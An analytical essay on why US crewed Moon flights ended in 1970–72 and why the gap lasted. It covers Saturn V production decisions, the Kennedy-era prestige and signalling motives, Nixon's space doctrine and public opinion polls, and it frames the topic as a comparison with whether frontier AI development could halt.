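# Why crewed exploration beyond low Earth orbit stopped, and whether frontier AI development could stop for the same reasons

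## What stopped in 1972, and what an explanation must account for

Low Earth orbit is the region from about 160 to 2,000 kilometres above the Earth, where nearly all crewed spacecraft have flown. Only the United States has launched crews beyond it. Between December 1968 and December 1972 NASA, the US space agency, sent nine crews to the Moon, roughly 384,000 kilometres away, under its Apollo programme, and six of them landed. After that no crew left low Earth orbit until April 2026. The highest anyone flew in the 53 years between was about 1,400 kilometres, on Polaris Dawn, a private SpaceX flight in September 2024.

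Apollo is an unusual case because the technology worked and the United States stopped using it anyway. The reasons are therefore of interest to anyone who wonders whether frontier AI development (training AI models more capable than any that exist, as distinct from selling and using existing ones) could stop too. But an explanation has to work for the Moon flights before anyone can apply it to AI, and the dates matter a good deal in testing that.

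### From fifteen rockets to the last landing

In 1961, President John F. Kennedy set Apollo the goal of landing people on the Moon before the end of the decade. The crews flew on the Saturn V, a three-stage rocket 111 metres tall and the only one to carry people to the Moon before 2026. The Space Shuttle, a partly reusable winged spacecraft, carried crews and cargo to low Earth orbit from 1981 to 2011 but could not go beyond it. The International Space Station is a laboratory about 400 kilometres up. The United States, Russia and their partners began assembling it in 1998, and crews have lived there continuously since 2000.

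NASA contracted for fifteen Saturn Vs and kept the option of a second production run, according to NASA's *50 Years Ago*, a short history of the cancellations. Apollo 11 made the first landing in July 1969 on the sixth rocket. NASA planned to use the remaining nine for nine more landings, ending with Apollo 20.

Accounts differ on when Saturn V production ended because they refer to two different decisions. Weitering's *On this day in space! Aug. 1, 1968* uses the date on which James Webb, then NASA's administrator, refused to fund long-lead items (parts that suppliers must start on well in advance) for any Saturn V after the fifteenth. *The Apollo Spacecraft*, a detailed NASA chronology, lists the decision to suspend production under January 1970. Without the long-lead items, no sixteenth rocket could be built on a normal schedule, so Webb in effect closed the line almost a year before anyone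 walked on the Moon.

Webb's 1968 refusal to order more rockets was still reversible, however. According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the lunar missions, when the new Nixon administration trimmed NASA's budget request in April 1969, Webb's successor, Thomas Paine, maintained that the country would not permanently lose the ability to build Saturn Vs. But in January 1970 NASA announced that it would suspend production after the fifteenth vehicle. In February Paine told Congress that the suspension was one of the "hard choices" behind a budget request of $3.333 billion, more than $500 million below the previous year's. By June, according to *Managing the Design Phase*, which covers the development of the Skylab space station, he had conceded that there was no possibility of building more. In January 1973, a few weeks after the last Moon flight, the Marshall Space Flight Center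 in Alabama began to phase out the capability to manufacture the rockets, according to *SP-4011 Skylab*, another NASA chronology.

The limit of fifteen rockets capped the number of landings at ten. Apollo 20 was the first landing to be cancelled. Deputy Administrator George Low told reporters in Houston on 4 January 1970 that NASA had dropped it, though some accounts credit the announcement to Paine, who held a press conference on the programme's future nine days later. NASA wanted Apollo 20's Saturn V to launch Skylab, the first American space station. Webb had ruled out building another Saturn V, and NASA later described using Apollo 20's as the only viable solution. On 7 January headquarters ordered the Houston centre to stop work on lunar module 14 and delete the requirement for the mission's spacesuits. The remaining flights would leave every six months instead of every four.

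Apollo 13 then failed on its way to the Moon in April 1970, and its crew came home without landing. On 2 September Paine, who had resigned and had two weeks left in the job, cancelled two more missions, Apollo 15 and Apollo 19. Two scientific review boards had strongly recommended flying all six that remained, and *Where No Man Has Gone Before* says Paine made the cut reluctantly, to keep resources for whatever would follow Apollo. NASA renumbered the other four as 14 to 17, which is why many later accounts, including *Moonport*, call the cancelled flights 18 and 19.

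NASA had the rockets for the two landings it cancelled in September. After Paine's announcement, three Saturn Vs had no Moon mission to fly; one launched Skylab in May 1973 and the other two ended up as museum pieces. Webb's cap on production can therefore explain why there was no Apollo 21, and partly explain why there was no Apollo 20, but not why NASA gave up the other two landings.

In August 1971 President Richard Nixon also proposed canceling Apollo 16 and 17, but he kept them after Caspar Weinberger, the deputy director of the budget office, argued for doing so. Nixon approved the Space Shuttle on 5 January 1972, before either mission had flown. Eugene Cernan and Harrison Schmitt left the Moon on 14 December 1972 and returned to Earth with Ronald Evans on 19 December. The decision that made theirs the last Apollo landing had been made more than two years earlier. The ending is therefore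 best understood as the series of decisions from 1968 to 1972, with the last flight as their delayed result.

### Artemis II and the present schedule

Artemis is NASA's current programme for returning people to the Moon. Its crews travel in a capsule called Orion on top of the Space Launch System, a rocket that first flew, without a crew, in November 2022. Artemis II took off on 1 April 2026 with Reid Wiseman, Victor Glover and Christina Koch of NASA and Jeremy Hansen of the Canadian Space Agency. They flew around the Moon without landing or entering lunar orbit, and returned on 10 April. They travelled as far as 252,756 miles (about 406,800 kilometres) from Earth, which NASA gives as a human record. The flight ended the long gap in crewed flights beyond low Earth orbit, but as of December 2026 nobody has stood on the Moon since Cernan and Schmitt.

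Artemis III, the next crewed flight in the programme, was to have landed on the Moon, but on 27 February 2026 NASA changed it to a test in low Earth orbit (NASA, 2026). The crew is to practise meeting and docking Orion with test versions of the two landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are developing. Up to two astronauts will enter Blue Origin's lander, while SpaceX's will stay empty, according to a July description by NASA. The first landing moves to Artemis IV, which NASA was aiming in February to fly in early 2028, with a second landing on Artemis V late that year.

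These dates have shifted. The Artemis III test was originally planned for mid-2027, but by late April it had slipped to late 2027, according to Space.com's *Artemis 3 has been pushed to late 2027* (2026). On 23 October officials again gave mid-2027 as the target, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026), but they had no firm launch date, according to Wall's *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight* (2026). By then the goal for the landing had become the end of 2028, and NASA administrator Jared Isaacman acknowledged a range of challenges in meeting it, according to Aviation Week's *NASA Updates Human Moon Mission Plans* (2026). NASA's 4 November statement, *NASA Shares Plans to Accelerate Artemis, Return to Moon* (Deal, 2026), still had Artemis III as the next step.

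On this schedule, a second crew will leave low Earth orbit in 2028 at the earliest, so the return so far consists of one flight of nearly ten days. That flight shows that NASA was able to send a crew beyond low Earth orbit again, but whether it can keep doing so is still open.

### Three questions and four tests

The question of why nobody went back to the Moon usually combines three questions. The first is why officials, within about four years, stopped ordering rockets, cancelled three landings and chose a vehicle that could not leave low Earth orbit. The second is why the gap lasted so long, and the answer has to hold across ten US presidents and the collapse of the Soviet Union. The third is why the US set out to return, and the answer has to identify what had changed by the time Congress paid for Artemis. A good answer to one of these can be a poor answer to the others. Nixon's budget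 for 1971 may explain why Apollo 18 and 19 never flew, but it explains very little about why nobody was going to the Moon in 1995.

The cause that starts a halt can differ from the cause that keeps it going. Suppose a woman who runs every morning sprains an ankle and stops. The ankle heals in six weeks, but a year later she is still not running because she has taken on an early shift. Moon flights happen only if a government funds them every year for most of a decade, so a halt continues if governments do nothing. Even a quite weak cause can therefore keep such a halt going, as long as nothing stronger pushes the other way.

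Four tests help to sort the proposed causes. None proves that a factor was a cause, but each can show that a factor does not explain what its supporters claim it explains.

The timing test requires a cause to come before what it is said to explain. If a bakery closed in March and a supermarket opened across the road in June, the supermarket's trade did not close the bakery. But the baker may have heard in January that the supermarket was coming, and an expectation can have effects before the expected event happens. The test has to be applied separately to each decision that led to the end of Apollo. Webb's refusal of August 1968 came before Apollo 11 and Apollo 13, while the cancellations of September 1970 came after both, so the same proposed cause may pass for the later decision and fail for the earlier one.

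According to the change test, a factor that stayed the same cannot by itself explain why something changed. If a man who has always driven an hour to work starts arriving late in May, the length of the drive alone cannot explain it. Something else must have changed, such as new roadworks, although they would not have delayed him if he lived round the corner. Similarly, the Moon was as far away in 1969, when astronauts landed on it, as in 1975, when none did. Distance alone cannot explain that difference, even if it makes every other difficulty worse.

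The comparison test checks whether outcomes differ between cases that have a proposed cause and cases that lack it. Suppose three of six people who ate together fall ill. Mussels are a likely cause if only those three ate them, and a less likely one if people who ate none are ill too. This is the hardest test to apply to Moon flights because there are so few cases. Only one country has sent anyone, and the countries that tried or planned to do so differ from it in many ways. A comparison that goes against an explanation should therefore weaken it, but usually not rule it out.

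Finally, if a cause of the long gap is removed, flights should resume unless another cause also blocks them. If they don't resume, the suspected cause may have been irrelevant, or it may have been one of several. A resumption is therefore much better evidence than a continued halt. Rockets also take many years to design and build, so flights could resume long after the obstacle had gone, and a few years without flights after its removal would not settle the question.

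### The six explanations

Most of the common explanations for the halt could be true together, and their supporters do not always say which of the three questions they are answering. Here is each explanation in one sentence.

- The United States paid for Apollo because of what the feat would show other countries about American power, and once Apollo 11 had shown it, the reason for paying was gone.
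- Voters and their representatives wanted the money for other things, on Earth and nearer to home.
- Getting people to the Moon cost too much, chiefly because each kilogram was so expensive to launch, and nobody found a way to make it much cheaper.
- There was nothing on the Moon that anyone could bring back or do there at a profit, so no private money took over when public money ran short.
- Officials became unwilling to risk losing a crew in deep space, especially after Apollo 13.
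- The Shuttle, and later the space station, took up the money, the workforce and the political support that another Moon programme would have needed, and leaving them became too costly.

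## The prestige motive and its satisfaction

The simplest explanation of the ending is that Apollo had done its job. A government acts from a prestige motive when it pays for a feat because of what the feat shows other countries about its power. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The United States paid for Apollo to show that it was superior to the Soviet Union.
2. Apollo 11 showed it.
3. Landing again would have shown little more.
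4. No new feat promised enough prestige to justify its price.
5. So the government stopped paying for Moon flights.

The fifth statement does not quite follow from the other four, because a government can have several reasons for buying something and may keep buying it after losing one of them. The argument also depends on the unstated premise that no other reason, such as science or profit, was strong enough by itself to justify funding Moon flights. Kennedy's own officials more or less accepted this premise from the start.

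### Why Kennedy paid for Apollo

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. Eight days later Kennedy asked his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, whether there was any space project with dramatic results that the United States could win. Johnson replied in *Evaluation of Space Program* (1961) that other countries would tend to align themselves with the power they expected to win in the long run, and that people increasingly saw achievements in space as a sign of which power that would be.

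Wernher von Braun, who directed NASA's rocket centre in Alabama, made the case for a Moon landing in a letter to Johnson of 29 April. The Soviet Union already had a rocket that could lift 14,000 pounds into orbit, so he expected that it would probably be first with a small space laboratory and might also be first to send someone around the Moon. But landing people there and bringing them home required a rocket about ten times as powerful, and he thought it unlikely that either country had one. He gave the United States an "excellent chance" of landing first. The difficulty of a landing was part of its appeal, because the Soviet lead mattered much less for a feat that was still beyond both countries.

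On 8 May Webb and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, sent Johnson *Recommendations for Our National Space Program* (1961), which NASA's historians call the charter for Apollo. They listed four reasons for a space project: science, commerce, military use and national prestige. They wrote that the United States was not behind in the first three, but that the Soviet Union led in spectacular feats, which brought prestige even when their other value was "marginal or economically unjustified". They wanted a deliberate decision to pursue projects for prestige.

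Kennedy made the case in public on similar grounds. He told Congress in May 1961 that no other space project of the period would be "more impressive to mankind", and said at Rice University in September 1962 that a nation hoping to lead others could not stay behind in the space race. According to *Lessons from the Past* (Logsdon, 2014), an archival study by a historian of space policy, most Americans opposed the spending required, but Kennedy paid little attention to the polls.

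Kennedy was blunter in private. On 21 November 1962 he taped a meeting with Webb and other officials to decide whether Apollo needed about $400 million more that year. Dwayne Day's *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House* records the exchange. Kennedy asked whether the Moon landing was NASA's top priority, and Webb answered that it was one of several. Kennedy disagreed. The programme mattered for "international political reasons", he said, and reaching the Moon second would be "like being second any time". He pointed out that the government was spending $7 million on desalination and $7 billion on space, which he could justify only by defence and because the Soviet Union had made space "a test of the system". Otherwise the government should not spend such sums, he said, "because I'm not that interested in space". For him, the only justification for moving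 this fast was the hope of showing that the United States had started behind and, "by God, we passed them".

The memos of 1961 match what Kennedy said at the meeting, that beating the Soviet Union was the only justification for the pace and the cost. He did have a reason to state this priority starkly, since he was pressing a reluctant subordinate. Literary Hub's *The Political Drama That Almost Grounded Project Apollo* reads his remark about not being interested more narrowly, as a comment on the scientific side of the programme that Webb was defending. That may be right, but it makes little difference here, because Kennedy gave the Soviet justification in the same remarks.

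Other officials had broader aims. Webb wanted the United States to be pre-eminent in all space activity, and restated this in a letter to Kennedy nine days after the meeting. Johnson's memo of April 1961 called crewed exploration of the Moon essential "whether or not we are first", because even greater feats would require the knowledge and experience gained from it. Either view would have been a reason to continue after 1969. But Johnson, president from 1963 to 1969, did not fund a successor to Apollo, so his memo is weak evidence that the broader motive could secure much funding.

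By 1963 Kennedy himself was uneasy about the programme. The JFK Library (2011) describes a recording from that September in which he told Webb that it needed a military use, because without one "it does look like a stunt".

### Why the first landing was worth the most

Alexander MacDonald, a former NASA chief economist, prefers to describe Apollo as a costly signal, an action that conveys information because it is expensive and hard to fake. In a 2017 interview rebroadcast by The Planetary Society's *Space Policy Edition* (2026), he compares it to the peacock's tail. The tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can carry well, so other birds can take a good tail as a sign of health.

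MacDonald's book *The Long Space Age* applies this to the Cold War by modelling two countries that compete for allies (summarised in Salter's 2017 review). Potential allies want to join the stronger side but don't know which side that is. Both rivals have reason to boast, so their boasts are weak evidence of strength. A successful space programme is better evidence because a weak country could not carry it out. MacDonald asks listeners to imagine living in Ghana or Thailand in 1957, when most news of either superpower might be propaganda, but a person could pick up a Soviet satellite's radio signal for themselves.

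A signal of this kind loses most of its value after the first time, as a calculation with invented numbers can show. Suppose observers abroad think there is a 50 per cent chance that the United States is a strong country. They expect a strong country to succeed in a first landing 80 per cent of the time and a weak one 10 per cent. After one success, they should raise their estimate that the country is strong to 89 per cent. But a country that has landed once can probably do it again, whether or not it is strong, so suppose the success rates for the second attempt are 95 per cent and 85 per cent. A second success then raises the estimate by only about one point, to 90 per cent, while a failure lowers it by about sixteen, to 73 per cent.

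Different numbers would give different gains, and observers would learn more from a more ambitious second mission than from a plain repeat. The calculation also leaves out what a rival does in the meantime. Still, it makes premise 3 plausible without assuming that foreigners are fickle or that television audiences get bored, because observers have already learned most of what a landing could teach them about American power.

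MacDonald thinks signalling can explain, as prestige cannot, why Kennedy proposed to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that their countries go to the Moon together. Kennedy made the offer in June 1961, ten days after announcing the lunar goal. A president who only wanted glory would be unlikely to share it, but an expensive joint project would be a credible sign that he wanted to cooperate. Kennedy may also have wanted a way out of the lunar goal. NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*, an analysis of the 1962 meeting, describes him as quietly looking for ways to back out of his commitment, and he repeated the offer at the United Nations in September 1963, the month of the "stunt" recording. Whether he had one of these motives or both, he wanted a political result and would apparently have accepted a different way of getting it.

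Officials believed that feats in space could sway other countries, and that belief is enough to explain the spending, even if no country actually chose its allies because of Apollo. Webb suggested in the 1962 meeting that John Glenn's orbital flight had helped Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis, but he was guessing, and he was defending his budget.

### Nixon's loss of interest

Nixon at first got everything from Apollo 11 that Kennedy had hoped for. *When Nixon Stopped Human Exploration* (Logsdon, 2014) reports that he called the mission "the greatest week in the history of the world since the Creation". In November he sat through a rainstorm to watch Apollo 12 take off. By December 1969, after two landings, he was telling his associates that six more trips to the Moon seemed unnecessary. Peter Conrad, the commander of Apollo 12, took his crew to the White House that month and left "disappointed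 and disillusioned" at how little Nixon seemed to care. Within the next nine months, a photograph of the Earth rising over the Moon, taken on Apollo 8, disappeared from the wall of the Oval Office.

Logsdon finds the same mood among Nixon's staff. Peter Flanigan, an assistant to the president, recalled a feeling in the White House that the country "had had enough excitement" in space for the time being. Clay Whitehead, the aide whose judgement on space Logsdon rates highest, said that neither NASA nor anyone else had ever presented a "compelling reason to push space". Logsdon concludes that once the race was over, Nixon saw little benefit, at home or abroad, in more landings.

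Nixon had less to gain from a Moon landing than Kennedy did, because the United States had already beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon. Indifference to space cannot explain why Kennedy started Apollo and Nixon ended it, since both presidents expressed it. The Space Review's *After Apollo*, a review of Logsdon's later book on Nixon, reports that he told an adviser in 1971, "I don't give a damn about space". Kennedy had said much the same to Webb nine years earlier.

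Nixon did not act alone. Paine, the head of NASA, cancelled Apollo 15 and 19 in September 1970, and Logsdon himself writes that the retreat from the Moon "had several parents, not just Richard Nixon". But Paine was working under a budget set by Nixon, which was so tight partly because the White House put a low value on further landings.

### The price of a new feat

If another Moon landing was worth little, NASA's obvious move was to offer something new. On 4 August 1969, two weeks after the first landing, it presented a plan to the Space Task Group, a panel that Nixon had set up under his vice president, Spiro Agnew. A crew would leave for Mars on 12 November 1981 and arrive on 9 August 1982. The group concluded in its September report that NASA could land people on Mars within fifteen years, but according to NASA's copy of the report, its members had also encountered doubts about the expense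 and about another "crash program".

Even a lesser plan, which The Space Review describes as the one the group ultimately recommended, included a lunar base, space stations for 50 and then 100 people, and a first expedition to Mars as early as 1986. When Paine asked Nixon to choose the second of the group's options, Flanigan sought the budget office's opinion. According to the Bureau of the Budget's *Space Task Group Report* (1969), its staff thought the cost estimates were too low, so even the stated increases were probably too small. Nixon waited nearly six months before issuing a statement on space policy in March 1970. He promised no crash programme and told NASA to compete for money like everyone else.

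Mars was worth less to Nixon than the Moon had been to Kennedy because it would have cost more and nobody was racing the United States there. The timing was also worse politically. In 1962 NASA was aiming to land on the Moon in late 1967 or early 1968, within the second term that Kennedy hoped to win. The Mars crew would have arrived more than five years after Nixon had to leave office. Logsdon does not list timing among Nixon's reasons, so its role is an inference from the calendar, but a president gets very little prestige from funding a mission that lands under a later president.

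Premise 4 is probably the least certain of the four, because it concerns a feat nobody attempted. A landing on Mars would surely have impressed the world, but the documents show that the people who would have had to pay for it did not think it worth the money.

### What the 1966 budget peak means

NASA's budget peaked in 1966, at nearly 4.4 per cent of all federal spending, and had been shrinking for three years when Armstrong stepped onto the Moon. Its share of the non-military money that Congress votes each year fell from 19 per cent in 1966 to just above 8 per cent by the time Nixon took office, according to Logsdon's figures. A landing in July 1969 cannot have caused a fall that began in 1966, so the simplest version of the argument, that Apollo 11 ended the spending, fails the timing test.

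But the fall does not show that the motive had weakened by 1966 either. Designing a rocket and building the factories, test stands and launch pads costs far more per year than flying it. If a programme costs $20 billion to build over eight years and $1 billion a year to fly, its spending will peak around the middle of those eight years and drop steeply before the first crew leaves, even if the government is as keen as ever.

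The dates fit this better than they first appear to. In 1962 NASA planned to land in late 1967 or early 1968, so the budget's 1966 peak came only a year or two before the planned landing. The Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts on the launch pad in January 1967, then delayed the program by more than a year, and the lunar module was not ready to land until the summer of 1969. According to NASA's analysis, extra money would not have made it ready sooner, because its designers had to solve technical problems first. Delay therefore accounts for much of the three-year gap between the peak and the landing.

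But construction spending falls for good only if the government starts nothing new. Between 1966 and 1968, Johnson approved none of NASA's proposals for what should follow Apollo and left the decision to his successor. Apollo 11 had not yet flown, so satisfied pride was not his reason. He may have been counting on Apollo's expected success, or he may have wanted the money for something else, which the next section covers.

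The prestige motive can still explain part of what happened before the landing, if the aim was only to be first. In August 1968, eleven months before the landing, Webb refused to order parts for a sixteenth Saturn V. His refusal is hard to explain as a reaction to victory, but it makes more sense if fifteen rockets were thought enough to win, since the race then gave him no reason to buy another. Kennedy's goal was a landing by the end of the decade, and he had set no goal beyond it.

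When Paine gave up two landings in September 1970, NASA had already built the rockets for them. Only the marginal cost remained, meaning the extra cost of one more flight once the vehicles and facilities exist. The end of construction cannot explain why officials would not pay even that. The loss of interest after Apollo 11 came before the cancellations and helps explain them, as do the tight budget and the failure of Apollo 13.

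### Why astronauts kept flying

The United States kept sending people into space after 1969. Under Nixon, it flew Apollo 16 and 17, launched three crews to Skylab and approved the Shuttle. This needs explaining if the prestige motive was satisfied in 1969, because the country could then have stopped crewed flight altogether.

MacDonald answers that stopping is also a signal. Once a country is known for doing something expensive, giving it up suggests that the country can no longer afford it. He sums this up with the old saying that a luxury once acquired becomes a necessity. He adds that Nixon reportedly told a NASA official that the Shuttle would have to go ahead even if it was a poor investment, because people were now in space and the United States had better be among them.

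A 1971 memo supports MacDonald's reading. On 12 August, with the White House planning to drop the last two Apollo flights, Weinberger (1971) told Nixon in *Future of NASA* that cancelling them would be a mistake. The flights gave Americans a lift and gave the rest of the world "an equally needed look at American superiority". Cancelling them would seem to confirm a belief he feared was spreading at home and abroad, that "our best years are behind us". Kennedy had campaigned in 1960 on almost the same worry, that people might think America's "high noon has passed". Weinberger advised Nixon to accompany any cancellation with an announcement that he was funding the Shuttle or some other major project. That advice makes sense only if Weinberger expected foreigners and voters to see cancellation alone as a sign of decline. Nixon read the memo "with interest" and agreed with it, according to a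 White House note of 13 September.

Nixon had a similar concern after Apollo 13. Logsdon thinks Nixon would have liked to end the flights at once but did not want the country to look as if it were quitting after a failure.

The Shuttle suited a government that wanted to avoid appearing to retreat without paying for another triumph. George Low of NASA recommended it in October 1970 as a way to keep people flying "without a commitment to a major new manned mission goal". According to NASA's *Space Shuttle*, Nixon said when he announced it that American pre-eminence in aerospace would be part of its "payload". Besides prestige, the Shuttle promised military uses and jobs in California, a state Nixon wanted to win in 1972.

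The prestige motive survived Apollo 11, so "satisfied" is not quite the right word, but the motive now supported much less spending. In 1962 Kennedy was talking about five or six billion dollars a year for space. In 1971, after nine years of inflation, Weinberger was asking for $3.3 to $3.4 billion, about $400 to $500 million more than the White House had planned to spend.

This amendment is risky because a motive that explains both stopping and continuing can seem to explain anything, but it does rule some things out. If officials feared appearing to retreat, they should have resisted ending crewed flight entirely and preferred the cheapest programme that avoided that appearance, and they did both. The same fear should have made them reluctant to give up the Moon, but after December 1972 it evidently was not strong enough to make them send anyone back.

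### Three versions, and a Soviet landing

People who say the race ended can mean that the United States had won, so another landing would prove nothing more. They can also mean that the Soviet Union had dropped out, leaving nobody to beat, or that relations between the two countries had improved, so winning mattered less. All three were partly true by the early 1970s and are easily confused, but they have different implications.

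The documents best support the first version. Nixon's remark about six more landings came five months after the victory, and his aides talked about having had enough, without mentioning Soviet withdrawal. The second version is hard to reconcile with 1962, when, according to NASA's analysis, there was no solid evidence of a Soviet lunar programme and Soviet leaders had not yet committed themselves to a landing. Kennedy nevertheless called it a race and kept funding it. He could do so without a visible opponent because he could not be sure there wasn't one. By 1970 that uncertainty mattered less, since a Soviet crew could no longer be first.

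The third version fits the dates poorly. Logsdon notes that much had changed between the two countries by the time of the landing, but their main agreement to limit nuclear weapons came in May 1972, twenty months after Paine cancelled the last two missions. Weinberger was still writing about American superiority in August 1971. Relations worsened again around 1980, but no American returned to the Moon. By the removal test, better relations cannot have been the only thing preventing flights, though once the Saturn V was gone, new flights would have taken years anyway.

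One way to separate the versions is to imagine a Soviet landing. Suppose first that two cosmonauts had landed in early July 1969, two weeks before Armstrong. Apollo 11 would have flown with the same rocket and crew, but Kennedy's purpose would have failed. When Gagarin reached orbit first, Kennedy responded by choosing a harder feat in which the Soviet lead counted for less. Nixon might have done the same, and the plan for Mars would have reached him at a much better moment. Or he might have decided that the contest was lost and that the money was better spent elsewhere. The prestige motive is consistent with either choice. But in either case, Flanigan seems unlikely to have said that winter that the country had had enough excitement.

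Suppose that the cosmonauts had landed in the summer of 1970, after two American landings and the failure of Apollo 13. If winning was all that mattered, this should have changed very little, because the Soviet Union would have been second. If having a rival was what mattered, American interest should have revived. That September, Paine would have been deciding whether to cancel two flights for which he already had the rockets. A Soviet crew would have just returned from the Moon, and others might have been about to leave. A year later, Weinberger feared that cancelling two flights would look like national decline, and his case for keeping them would have been much easier to make with a competitor on the Moon.

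Most likely, then, Apollo 18 and 19 would have flown. What would have followed is harder to guess. To match a continuing Soviet programme, the United States would have had to restart production of the Saturn V or build another rocket, and whether Nixon would have paid for that probably depends on how often cosmonauts returned to the Moon. Landing first brought the most prestige, but staying away while a rival kept landing would also have hurt American prestige. If so, Apollo 11 could end the flights only because no Soviet crew followed it, and a Chinese landing could give the United States a reason to pay for them again.

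## Public opinion and the competition for federal money

Nixon and his aides had lost interest in the Moon by the end of 1969. According to a popular account, the whole country did the same: Americans loved Apollo, watched the landing and grew bored, and Congress stopped paying because voters no longer cared. The historian Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, recalls hearing a version of this within weeks of starting work at NASA in 1990, and many times afterwards. People told him all would be well if the agency had the popular support it enjoyed in the 1960s. Kauffman also argues in *Selling Outer Space*, a book on how Kennedy's government won funding for Apollo, that Americans' fascination with a Moon mission encouraged Congress to spend enormous sums on it.

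Launius reviewed the polls and found that the public had never been very keen on crewed exploration. If he is right, a loss of public enthusiasm can't explain why it stopped, contrary to the popular account.

### What the pollsters asked

Pollsters asked whether Apollo was worth its cost, whether the government should pay to send people to the Moon, and whether it was spending too much on space. Answers to these questions could differ, because someone could be glad of the landing and still think NASA's budget was too large.

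Launius found a majority saying that Apollo was worth the cost only once, in July 1969, when the first landing took place and the figure was 53 per cent. In 1967 Harris, a polling firm, had asked whether the space programme was worth $4 billion a year. A third said yes and 54 per cent said no, according to a review of old polls in the Huffington Post. In April 1970 Harris asked whether landing on the Moon had been worth $4 billion a year for nine years, and 39 per cent said yes and 56 per cent said no, according to The New Atlantis, a journal that analysed six decades of surveys on space.

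Opponents of paying for Moon flights outnumbered supporters in nearly all the polls that Launius collected from the 1960s, though in 1967 the margin was only 46 per cent to 43. The exception was October 1965, the only time that more than half of the public was in favour, almost four years before anyone landed on the Moon.

Throughout the 1960s, between 45 and 60 per cent of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space. Fewer wanted cuts when asked what to do with the budget. In the summer of 1965 a third wanted to reduce it and 16 per cent wanted to increase it, and three and a half years later the figures were 40 and 14 per cent. Launius also writes that about 80 per cent have favoured the status quo since 1965. That is hard to reconcile with the 1965 answers, in which at most about half of the public wanted the budget unchanged. He warns that answers about funding are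 extremely sensitive to wording.

Mentioning the price made a particularly large difference. In May 1961 the polling firm Gallup told people that sending a man to the Moon might cost $40 billion, or about $225 per person, before asking whether they wanted to spend it. *Pathways to Exploration* (2014), the National Research Council's review of crewed spaceflight for the US government, gives the wording. Based on that poll, The New Atlantis says the space programme was twice as popular when the cost wasn't mentioned. But in July 1967 a Harris poll found more opponents than supporters even without mentioning the price.

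Most Americans did not share Kennedy's wish to win a race either. In 1964 only 26 per cent agreed that the country should "go all out to beat the Russians" to the Moon, and 66 per cent called that not too important. A year later, 4 per cent put getting there before Russia among their top three priorities for the government. In a 1967 Harris poll, 60 per cent said they would not continue the programme at its present rate if the Russians were not in space, only six points more than the 54 per cent who thought it a waste of $4 billion a year as things stood. The two questions also differ in other ways, so the gap is a rough measure, but it suggests that the rivalry influenced officials much more than voters.

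### Opinion before and after the landing

The popular account passes the change test only if support had fallen by the time the government gave up on the Moon. Harris's polls of 1967 and 1970 are the fairest comparison, because both gave the cost as $4 billion a year. Opposition was 54 per cent in 1967, when the United States was still building Moon rockets, and 56 per cent in 1970, three months after NASA announced that it would stop. The share who thought the money well spent was, if anything, higher in 1970. Support of 53 per cent in July 1969 looks like a brief rise around the landing, and part of the drop to 39 per cent the following April may come from differences in the wording of the questions.

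Even that brief rise did not extend to Mars. Between 24 and 29 July 1969, starting on the day the Apollo 11 crew came home, Gallup found 39 per cent in favour of setting aside money for a Mars landing and 53 per cent against. Nixon rejected NASA's Mars plan over the following months, in line with majority opinion. Answers to the same question had barely changed thirty years later, with 43 per cent in favour and 54 per cent against.

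Some evidence suggests that the public grew bored with space exploration. In 1970 the *Philadelphia Sunday Bulletin* found that 70 per cent of its readers could not name the first man on the Moon. The political scientist Howard McCurdy, interviewed for Scientific American's *Apollo 8*, also points to a fall in enthusiasm. The share of Americans who wanted the government to "do more" in space peaked at about 30 per cent in late 1968, level with the share who wanted it to "do less". In 1969 "do more" fell to nearly 20 per cent and "do less" rose to around 40.

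This fall in enthusiasm came before the cancellations of 1970, so it could have contributed to them. But it came after Webb refused to order more rockets and after two years of shrinking budgets, so it can't have caused those. It also came before Apollo 11 landed, so it can't have come from people tiring of Moon landings after watching one. As far as two differently worded questions can be compared, the fall only returned enthusiasm to its usual level. In 1965, when the government was spending close to the most it ever would on Apollo, just 16 per cent wanted a bigger space budget, roughly as few as when it gave up on the programme.

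A fall in support therefore can't explain the ending. Low support still might, if something else changed that made it matter.

### The Nixon space doctrine

Kennedy had put beating the Soviet Union ahead of the polls and other programmes. Launius quotes him complaining in his taped meeting with Webb that the space effort had "wrecked our budget, and all these other domestic programs".

Nixon had no comparable reason to overrule the public. In January 1970 he met Paine to explain why he had turned down the ambitious plans for the years after Apollo. According to Logsdon, Nixon told Paine that the polls and the people he talked to showed that "the mood of the people was for cuts in space".

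On 7 March 1970 Nixon turned this into a general rule, which Logsdon calls the Nixon space doctrine. Space was to become a normal, continuing activity of government, without a special claim to the highest priority. NASA's spending had to compete with everything else the government did and take its place "within a rigorous system of national priorities" (Nixon, 1970, *Statement About the Future of the United States Space Program*). He had already sent Congress a lower space budget for 1971, which he attributed to tight finances and the competing demands of other programmes.

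In the statement, Nixon promised further Apollo landings and said that Americans would eventually go to Mars, but he withdrew the protection that Kennedy had given to funding for exploration. Logsdon's research suggests that Nixon was also thinking about appearances. While his staff were drafting the statement, he warned them against praise for space that people might compare "invidiously" with his attitude to poverty. He did not want to seem to be taking money from social programmes for "spectacular crash programs".

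A 1965 Harris poll helps to show why the change of procedure mattered. It was one of the rare polls in which more people supported the space programme than opposed it. But when Harris asked whether the same $4 billion a year would be better spent on something else, between 51 and 58 per cent chose each alternative. Even desalination, which Kennedy had funded meagrely, won 57 per cent. So people could support the programme on its own and still rank it below every alternative Harris offered. That did NASA little harm while the president exempted it from such comparisons, but under Nixon's rule the government used them to set its budget.

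Low public support probably decided the matter only because Nixon saw no reason to override it. He approved the Shuttle in January 1972, and the next year 59 per cent of Americans still thought the country was spending too much on space. He may also have cited the polls to Paine because they supported what he already wanted to do. A president has room to follow his own preferences when few voters feel strongly. Callahan (2014), in *How Richard Nixon Changed NASA*, reports that after a talk by Logsdon, an audience member with long experience of space policy said Americans were not demanding a crewed Mars mission but were not resisting one much either. Logsdon agreed, and thought this meant only a president could change the country's course.

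### NASA's share of civilian spending

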